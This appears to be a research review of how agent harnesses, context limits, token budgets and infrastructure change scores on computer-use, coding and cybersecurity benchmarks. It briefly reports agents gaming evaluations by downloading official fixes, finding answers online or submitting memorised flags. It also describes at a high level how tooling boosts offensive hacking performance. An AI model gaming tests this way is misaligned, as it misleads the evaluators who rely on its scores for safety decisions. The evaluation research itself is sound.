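Agents that can use both the screen and the command line tend to use both. *HybridCUA* (2026) describes an agent that used the command line for 84% of its steps in operating-system tasks and the screen for 74% of its steps in Chrome. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that Qwen-UI-Agent used the command line in 92% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, about twice the share that Epoch AI thought suitable for a terminal or scripts. Some of those commands may only have looked up information, but a reviewer's judgment of which tasks call for the screen is a poor guide to which interface such an agent will use.

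Shi and colleagues trained a small model on nearly 5,000 successful runs that mixed screen actions with commands. On OSWorld, it scored 16.8 points higher and took 57% fewer steps than with the screen alone, though the training may account for part of this gain. But in *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software, the share of command-line actions had no clear link to success after the researchers adjusted for the model and the task.

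A model may also work much better in one mixed harness than in another. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, list results from WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that require agents to coordinate the screen and the command line. Two of the models ran in the same four harnesses, which makes this a small crossed design:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
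| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its own developer's harness and worst in the rival's. Opus scored 26 points higher than GPT-5.5 in Claude Code but 22 points lower in Codex CLI. Averaged over all four harnesses, the two models are almost equal, at 29.4% and 28.7%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this pattern comes from the models' training or from technical details such as the format of tool calls.

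### OSWorld 2.0 and longer tasks

In June 2026 XLANG Lab released a harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0*. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's rules, collect receipts from email and a bank's website, fill in a form, and notice a new email that arrives while it is working and changes the claim.

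All models see only screenshots and have up to 500 steps. The Claude models act through Anthropic's own computer-use tool, and the others write pyautogui commands. The harness pauses for three seconds after each action. Some runs allow several actions in a batch before the next screenshot:

| Model | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 |
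| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 |

Batching roughly halved the number of steps. It also raised the number of tasks completed, but only by about two for Opus 4.8 and five for Opus 4.7, so chance may explain some of the increase. A 500-step limit allows much more work when a step can hold several actions.

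The partial score gives credit for each check an agent passes, and tasks have 27 checks on average. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have equal partial scores. Opus 4.7 is ahead only in fully completing tasks, which is the figure Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts. These results are from June, and XLANG Lab notes that OpenAI and Meta have used the benchmark to test newer models, GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1.

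Even when agents could observe only screenshots, they didn't always work through the screen. Terminal commands made up about a quarter of all actions. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the screen. In about a third of the tasks the researchers examined for these two models, an agent bypassed the interface a user would see.

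The two styles led to different mistakes. In one task, the agent must record approved purchases in a workbook while new chat messages keep changing the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one approval.

The step limit no longer seems to be the main obstacle, at least for GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. The developers found that agents could usually click and write code well enough, but failed because they forgot requirements, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. The agents devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from errors.

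Some of these failures still involve the interface. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up window keeps moving. The model reads the screenshot correctly, but the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Slow models have the same problem in real-time games, though only six of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing in this way.

As in ARC-AGI-3, the harness may cause some of the forgetting. Ma and colleagues built a harness in which one copy of the model keeps a record of verified progress, a second does the next piece of work with a fresh context, and a third checks the result. With it, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine OSWorld 2.0 tasks (8.3%), compared with three in the official test. But the new harness also let the model use the command line directly, and the official test had run the model with reasoning turned off. Better memory may explain some of the six extra tasks,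 but we can't tell how many.

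## Coding benchmarks: swapping the harness under the same model

Coding agents need only text and a command line, so researchers can move a model from one harness to another fairly easily. Many experiments use SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a report of a problem, and edits the code to fix it. The scorer then runs tests to check whether the problem is gone. Researchers often use two subsets, the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the 500 human-checked tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

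### SWE-agent and the "agent-computer interface"

Early coding agents typed commands into a shell, the standard text interface of a Linux computer. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that models needed a better interface. A shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it usually prints nothing after an edit, so the model can't tell whether the edit worked. The paper introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for commands and feedback designed around a model's abilities.

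The SWE-agent harness added a file viewer, an editor and search commands to the shell. The viewer showed up to 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The editor replaced a range of lines in one step and displayed the result. It also ran a linter, a program that checks code for errors such as a missing bracket. If an edit introduced a serious error, the harness discarded the edit, showed the model the error and prompted it to try again. The search commands listed matches only if there were 50 or fewer, and otherwise returned a message suggesting a narrower search.

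Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Editor without the linter | 15.0% |
| No editor | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Shell only | 11.0% |

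The editor mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use shell commands that handle multi-line changes badly. The linter helped because one mistake tended to lead to more. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but 57.2% after one failed edit.

Searching one match at a time, as people do in a code editor, worked worse than having no search commands. The model kept moving to the next match until it had gone through all of them, which could use up its budget or context.

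Some of these differences are small. Three points on 300 tasks is nine tasks, so luck could explain part of the measured effect of the linter or the search commands. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points over the shell also overstates the effect of the interface, because SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt and the shell-only agent did not. When both have an example, the gain is 7 points.

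### mini-SWE-agent

In 2025 the same developers released mini-SWE-agent, which drops the viewer, the editor and the search commands. The model gets a shell and little else, and the core of the agent is about 100 lines of Python. On the project page, the developers ask what would happen if the agent "was 100x simpler, and still worked nearly as well". They reasoned that companies had trained earlier models mainly to chat, so the harness had to make up for the models' weaknesses, but that companies now train models specifically to write code as agents.

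Claude Sonnet 4 solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified in this harness, compared with the 70% Anthropic reported using its own unpublished harness. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74%. The table above uses different tasks, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large rise from GPT-4 Turbo's 11% with a shell. The maintainers of SWE-bench now use mini-SWE-agent to compare models under the same conditions.

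High scores in a simple harness don't prove that special tools have stopped helping. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested more directly whether they still help, using Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Opus 5 normally solved 35 or 36 of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and removing either the editing tools or the shell changed that result by at most one task. By contrast, removing the editor from SWE-agent had reduced the number of tasks GPT-4 Turbo solved by more than 40%.

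Weaker models still benefit from ready-made tools. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models in 176 settings, using one harness with interchangeable parts. Tools for reading, editing and searching files helped the models that were bad at using the shell. Models that were good at it did well with the shell alone and cost much less to run that way, because they could combine several operations in one command. An explicit plan also helped weaker models, by keeping them going long enough to attempt an edit. For stronger models, it mainly saved money by cutting repeated checks after the edit.

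So although a shell-only harness gives every model the same interface, it favours models that are better at using the shell. The tools in Fan and colleagues' study came with automatic error checks, much like SWE-agent's linter, and these checks may account for some of the benefit.

### Pass rates and tokens

In 2026 several groups swapped whole harnesses. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench. These benchmarks cover command-line work such as compiling programs, fixing faults and recovering data.

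| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: passed | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: passed | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points within each model, and with 50 tasks, most of these differences could be due to chance. Pass rates calculated from the paper's separate count of failures are slightly lower and differ by up to 10 points, but most of those differences could also be due to chance.

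The fortyfold difference in tokens is probably due largely to how the harnesses count them. Vats and Golev used each harness's own total. For OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, that total included cached input, which is repeated text that the provider has stored. Goose reported a single number with no breakdown. Dividing its tokens by its turns gives roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness normally resends the instructions and history every turn, and 750 tokens is hardly enough to hold them. Vats and Golev acknowledge that accounting may contribute to the gap, but they also say that forty times the tokens means about forty times the bill. That wouldn't follow even if the counts were right, because providers charge less for cached tokens.

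A much larger study found a far smaller gap in token use. The current version of *Harness-Bench* (Yao et al.) tests ten models in seven harnesses on 300 office and programming tasks, with 20,454 runs. Goose used about 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode about 331,000, a ratio of 1.3. The smaller study used different tasks and models, but that is unlikely to explain why its ratio was 40.

*Harness-Bench* gives partial credit on its tasks. On the 274 tasks that need no images, nine of the ten models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 39.2 points higher, with 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. This was partly because Qwen repeatedly called a tool named "read" or "read_file", which OpenCode offers and Goose doesn't. Other models in Goose read the files through the shell.

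No harness was best for every model, but choosing a different one for each model barely changed the average score. When Yao and colleagues chose harnesses on one set of tasks and tested them on another, the average score changed by no more than 0.14 points compared with using one harness for all models. The share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. An evaluator who looks only at the average score may therefore miss a harness effect on how many tasks are finished.

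### Comparing a swap with a rerun

Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, as did Vats and Golev, but agents' scores vary even when nothing changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of individual tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used, a difference at least as large as many reported harness effects.

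Liu and Han therefore compared harness swaps with reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model passed, averaged where there were several runs. The last column gives the largest gap between two runs of the same model in the same harness (technical faults removed one or two tasks from two of Qwen3.8-27B's runs):

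| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Largest gap between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 22 | 19 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20.5 | 19 | 18 | 3 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 | 1 |

Rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted most of the other SWE-bench Verified tasks. On those tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code is a full product and mini-SWE-agent is close to a bare shell.

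A single run can easily mislead. In the first run on the larger set of tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same with all three harnesses. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some combinations of model and harness did seem to produce real effects. On the same set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When Qwen hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 34 OpenCode attempts ended there. In *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode was this model's best harness. *Harness-Bench* used different tasks, but it also set the response limit to the maximum each model supports, so this setting may account for much of the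 reversal.

The cost difference between harnesses also depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest for Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash, with no detectable gain in tasks passed. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history grew with each step.

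Liu and Han also had to cut off internet access. In early runs with access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the official fix from GitHub, the same shortcut CAISI found. A comparison of harnesses with different levels of web access could measure how easily agents find the answer.

### When the context runs out

The harness matters much more when the model has little room for its history. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness. The control kept the full history and stopped the run when the history no longer fit. Once the history had filled half the available space, the other configuration kept the newest four tool results whole and cut older ones to their beginning and end. It also prevented some common command errors and warned the model when it was repeating a failed command.

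Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three context sizes:

| Context size | Full history | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 solved | 72 solved |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 solved | 87 solved |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 solved | 101 solved |

The new configuration solved two thirds more tasks with the smallest context, but made no difference with the largest, because almost no run reached the limit. Three other models also solved more tasks with the new configuration at the smallest context, though the gain varied.

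Lewis tested all the changes as a package, so shortening the history may not explain the whole gain. The new configuration also used about twice as many turns in the smallest context, because the control kept running out of context and stopping, so the gain came partly from doing more work. Fan and colleagues likewise found that managing the context helped mainly by preventing runs from overflowing, and that the benefit shrank as the context grew.

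A context of 20,480 tokens is very small by current standards. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone would fill about four fifths of it. The result is still relevant to small models on local hardware and to tasks long enough to fill a large context.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice among leading models of similar strength. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. They argue that the model depends on the harness to keep track of a long task and recover from errors, because the harness controls the model's memory.

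The experiment tested three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or history compression. The improved harness added history compression, simpler tool descriptions and retries. The full harness added self-checks at every step and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
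|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues report that the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much score variance as the model. Variance squares the differences, so in percentage points the harness effect was about three times as large as the model effect. A different model came first in each harness, but some gaps between models were only half a point, so several of the changes in rank could be due to chance.

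Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Just a Wrapper?*, using public data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. After they accounted for price and benchmark, the harness explained more of the remaining variation in accuracy than the model did. In the most extreme cases, a different harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But better models often cost more, so accounting for price may understate the model's effect. The study also mostly compared one general-purpose harness with harnesses built for a particular benchmark, and a different baseline could have given quite different results.

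These findings seem to contradict Liu and Han's, but the two studies chose their models differently. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which kept the model effect small. Liu and Han's models ranged from one that solved about a quarter of the hard tasks to one that solved more than 80%. Even among their four mid-strength models, the harness effect doesn't dominate. With repeated runs averaged, changing the harness moved those models' scores by 2.5 to 6.5 tasks out of 45, and changing the model moved scores by 3 to 9. Forty-five tasks are too few to say which effect is larger, but the two effects are not close to a ratio of 7.8.

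The harnesses differed too. Zhang and colleagues built theirs to be unequal, which shows how much a poor harness can hurt performance. Liu and Han used finished products whose developers had already dealt with the most obvious problems, so their results show how much a user is likely to gain by switching between good harnesses.

Task length probably matters, as Lewis's results suggest, but it can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, since both used SWE-bench Verified. The step limit may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash took more than 100 on Liu and Han's hard tasks. Under a tight limit, a harness that wastes steps on avoidable errors will cause more tasks to fail.

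A model can have the same pass rate in two harnesses but solve different tasks or have very different costs, so comparing pass rates alone can miss effects of the harness. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one of six harnesses but only five in all six, while GLM-4.7-F solved 62 in at least one and 15 in all six. These gaps alone don't show a strong harness effect, because a model that solves a task only some of the time would also rarely solve it in six runs out of six, even in a single harness.

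The argument behind the thesis also understates how much recovery from errors depends on the model. When Goose lacked a tool for reading files, several models switched to the shell, but Qwen3.8-27B often didn't. The harness was the same, so the difference came from the models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a poor harness, a poor match between model and harness, or too little context can lower a score by more than the gap between two similar models. Among mature harnesses with enough context, the choice of model usually has the larger effect on how many tasks an agent passes.

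### Neutral harnesses and vendors' own products

Terminal-Bench's leaderboard lists combinations of models and harnesses. Some entries use Terminus, a harness built by the benchmark's developers, and others use products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Terminus lets evaluators compare models under the same conditions, while the vendors' products are closer to what customers use. Vats and Golev cite two Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.5, 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The harness with the lower score used 65 times as many input tokens.

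Epoch AI shows every combination of model and harness in its chart, but its leaderboard and model pages list only the best one for each model. Listing the best result is reasonable for estimating what a model can do with a good harness, but it favours models that people have tried in more harnesses, since each extra attempt is another chance at a high score.

A model might do better in its vendor's own harness because the vendor can train it there. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be why Claude models did so well in Claude Code on one benchmark, and the WeaveBench results for computer use showed a large advantage for vendors' own harnesses. The coding results are less clear. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses. On the rest, it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant.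 In *Harness-Bench*, all three versions of GPT-5.6 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex on tasks without images, but lower on tasks with images.

### Memory, processors and broken tasks

Scores can change even when the model and harness stay the same, because agents install software, compile programs and run tests on a real machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the least and the most computing resources. This gap is statistically significant and larger than many of those between leading models.

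ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's experiments with six set-ups. It reports that giving agents up to about three times the resources a task specifies mainly prevents spurious failures, such as a container crashing through no fault of the agent. Resources beyond that help agents solve tasks they would otherwise fail, perhaps because they can use methods that need more memory. A strict limit therefore rewards economical solutions, while a loose one also rewards brute force. Either can be a fair test, but scores obtained under different limits aren't comparable.

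For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample resources first and then choosing limits that don't affect the results. Every task now allows eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out, and it used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so even a generous limit can affect one model more than another.

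Faults in the tasks can also shift scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their order almost unchanged. A fault that affects every agent similarly has little effect on a ranking, though it makes the scores a poor measure of how much the agents can do. Terminal-Bench's developers now require new runs after any change to the tasks or the agent's computing resources. If they change only the scorer, they can regrade the old runs.

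## Cybersecurity tests: tools and the risk of underestimating a model

Developers and governments use cybersecurity test scores to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs, so it matters whether a score is too low or too high. If a weak harness hides a model's hacking ability, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards, and it can't take back the weights once it has published them. If a strong harness does much of the hacking itself, evaluators may credit the model with skill that came from the harness's designers. The developer may then restrict a model that adds little danger and could have helped defenders.

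An underestimate is also harder to notice. Evaluators who suspect that a harness does too much can remove parts of it and rerun the test. But when a model fails, evaluators can't tell from the score whether a better harness would have changed the result. Attackers can also build their own harness.

### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. In two groups of tests, the model received the source code of a small program with a memory flaw and had to reply with an input that would trigger the flaw. It couldn't run the program and had to answer without any reasoning. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

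Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this format was unrealistically hard, since human researchers work by forming a guess, testing it and trying again. Their harness, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. The model could reason freely and take up to 16 steps, and the harness checked its answers automatically. These are the scores on the first group of tests, buffer overflows, where 1.00 is a perfect score:

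| Model | Meta's format, 1 attempt | Meta's format, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Google's headline result was a twentyfold increase in score, from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. That compares one attempt with many, but GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 even with a single attempt. The weaker models gained much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well by guessing 20 times in Meta's format as it did with Naptime's tools. The prompt was part of the problem because it didn't mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence that said so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

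On the second group, "advanced memory corruption", the headline increase from 0.24 to 0.76 had several causes. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's format. When Glazunov and Brand added software that detects memory errors more reliably, its score doubled to 0.32 with the same prompt, and 20 attempts raised it to 0.42. With Naptime, the score was only 0.36 with one attempt and 0.76 with 20. Some of the programs also had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it in 20 attempts, so the tools clearly helped, but by much less than the headline increase.

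A later discovery supported the view that Meta's format had hidden real ability. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how a successor to Naptime, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a real database program. Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored almost zero on buffer overflows in Meta's format.

### Cybench

Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which the agent must find a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 exercises from professional competitions. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

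The researchers ran the two best models in four harnesses. The standard one asked the model to write a reflection, a plan and other notes before each command. The others dropped these notes, added a live terminal session or added web search. Each model had three attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded:

| Harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with notes | 7 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
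| Commands only | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Live terminal | 8 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Web search | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The models tied in the standard harness, but Claude solved twice as many tasks with the live terminal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra options helped Claude but confused GPT-4o. But the differences are only a few tasks, so some could be due to chance.

The tight limits probably mattered more than the choice among these harnesses. An agent had 15 steps, with up to 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output at each, and its memory held only the last three rounds. Under these limits, no model working without hints solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. OpenAI's o1-preview often returned nothing until the researchers raised its output limit to 32,768 tokens. The other models could use at most 120,000 tokens per attempt. The UK AI Security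 Institute (AISI) now allows 50 million on similar exercises, about 400 times as many.

Two Claude models also refused some tasks, although the prompt described the exercise as a security assessment, and these refusals may have lowered their scores. Web access can raise scores. When CAISI checked Cybench transcripts, it found three cases where GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the answer online, and one where o3 had.

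### Palisade's simple agents

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level exercises. By late 2024, researchers had published scores of 29%, 40% and 72% on it. The 72% score came from EnIGMA, a harness with specialised interactive tools. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then reached 95% with a simpler design (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

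These four scores come from different models and task lists. Palisade excluded 15 tasks, mostly because they needed web pages that were no longer available, and solved 81 of the other 85. EnIGMA solved 72% of all 100 tasks. If it solved none of the 15 that Palisade excluded, it solved 85% of the rest. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excluded ten tasks as faulty.

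Palisade's own experiments give a better comparison. In the original harness, the model had ten actions, saw only the last five rounds, and received the first 500 characters of each result. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. Palisade then kept the full history, allowed 30 turns and up to 3,500 characters per result, and installed more software. It also had the model reason before each action and forced its output into a valid format. With five attempts, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks, or 81 when o1-preview wrote the plan.

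Several changes contributed to this gain. The agent solved eight fewer tasks with the old output format, four fewer with ten turns, and three fewer without the extra software. Turtayev and colleagues considered the reasoning step the most important improvement.

Some answers may have come from training data. An agent using GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. In one test, an agent found nine correct flags without being asked to solve the tasks, though seven of these may have been easy. Memorised answers make 95% a less reliable measure of hacking skill, but they would also have been available in the original harness, so they don't easily explain the increase from 43 to 79.

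### Incalmo

Naptime and Palisade mostly gave models better tools and more room to work. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) went further in *Incalmo* and let software carry out much of the attack. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers each. An attack counted as successful if at least one of five attempts, each up to 75 minutes long, reached at least one important computer or data set.

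With an expert-written prompt and a command line, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. In the Incalmo harness, it succeeded in 37, including 28 where all five attempts succeeded. There, the model chose among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another computer, and specialised programs carried them out, instead of the model writing commands itself. The harness also tracked what the agent had found and which computers it controlled.

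The researchers then varied the parts on smaller sets of networks:

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Incalmo with each of ten models | 6 to 9 of 10 networks, depending on the model |
| Without the record-keeping services | 1 to 5 fewer networks |
| 19 low-level actions instead of the high-level tasks | 0 of 10 networks with any model |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 planning and also carrying out every task | 0 of 3 networks |

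The harness mattered more than the choice of model in this experiment. Even small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 did better with Incalmo than much larger models did with a command line. Like a tool called "book cheapest flight", Incalmo's high-level tasks handled the part that the models were bad at.

The 37 of 40 is therefore a result for Sonnet 4 and Incalmo together. The model still had to choose what to do next in a network it hadn't seen. Caldera, an established attack program that doesn't use a language model, made little progress on the ten networks where the researchers tried it. But Caldera differs from Incalmo in more than the lack of a model, so its failure doesn't show how hard the planning was. A better check would be to keep Incalmo's programs and choose the tasks with a simple fixed rule.

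Whether to use the combined score depends on the decision. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code, so someone estimating what attackers could do should include its help. The score is less useful for deciding whether to restrict a new model, because small, older models do nearly as well with Incalmo. The test networks also had no defenders, and the attacks relied on known vulnerabilities, so the combined score doesn't show that Incalmo could break into a well-defended company.

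### Token budgets

In more recent tests, the main worry has shifted from missing tools to token budgets that run out too soon. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of its tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens.

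With compaction in the harness, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase, about five points per doubling, could be enough to change a safety decision.

Attempts allowed to run up to the 50-million limit cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. A tight limit therefore saves evaluators money across hundreds of runs, but it poorly represents a serious attacker, who could easily afford one long run. As McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, small budgets are still informative about attackers with few resources.

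Their paper covers ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF exercises, with five attempts per task. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. A model counted as still improving if the second half of its token budget added successes at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a low bar, since with 355 attempts per model, two successes in the second half are enough to clear it. The finding rules out a complete plateau, but doesn't mean every model would have gained much from a larger budget.

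Larger token budgets help more on some benchmarks than others. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit. Among models from the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a low limit can understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

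These experiments isolate the effect of the budget better than the effects of other parts of the harness. AISI says it can't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's, but differences between models in similar harnesses suggest that the ability to use a long budget well comes partly from the model.

### Simulated company networks in 2026

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

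Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level within the 100-million-token limit, so its successors must have succeeded partly because they used the tokens better. Running out of time is therefore also unlikely to be the only reason Sonnet 4 failed with a command line in the Incalmo study.

By July, AISI and CAISI were using The Last Ones to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, each with 100 million tokens. The best US models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

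Ten attempts may be too few to observe a rare success. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten, and the evaluators would then record no complete attack. The agencies tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off to reduce refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

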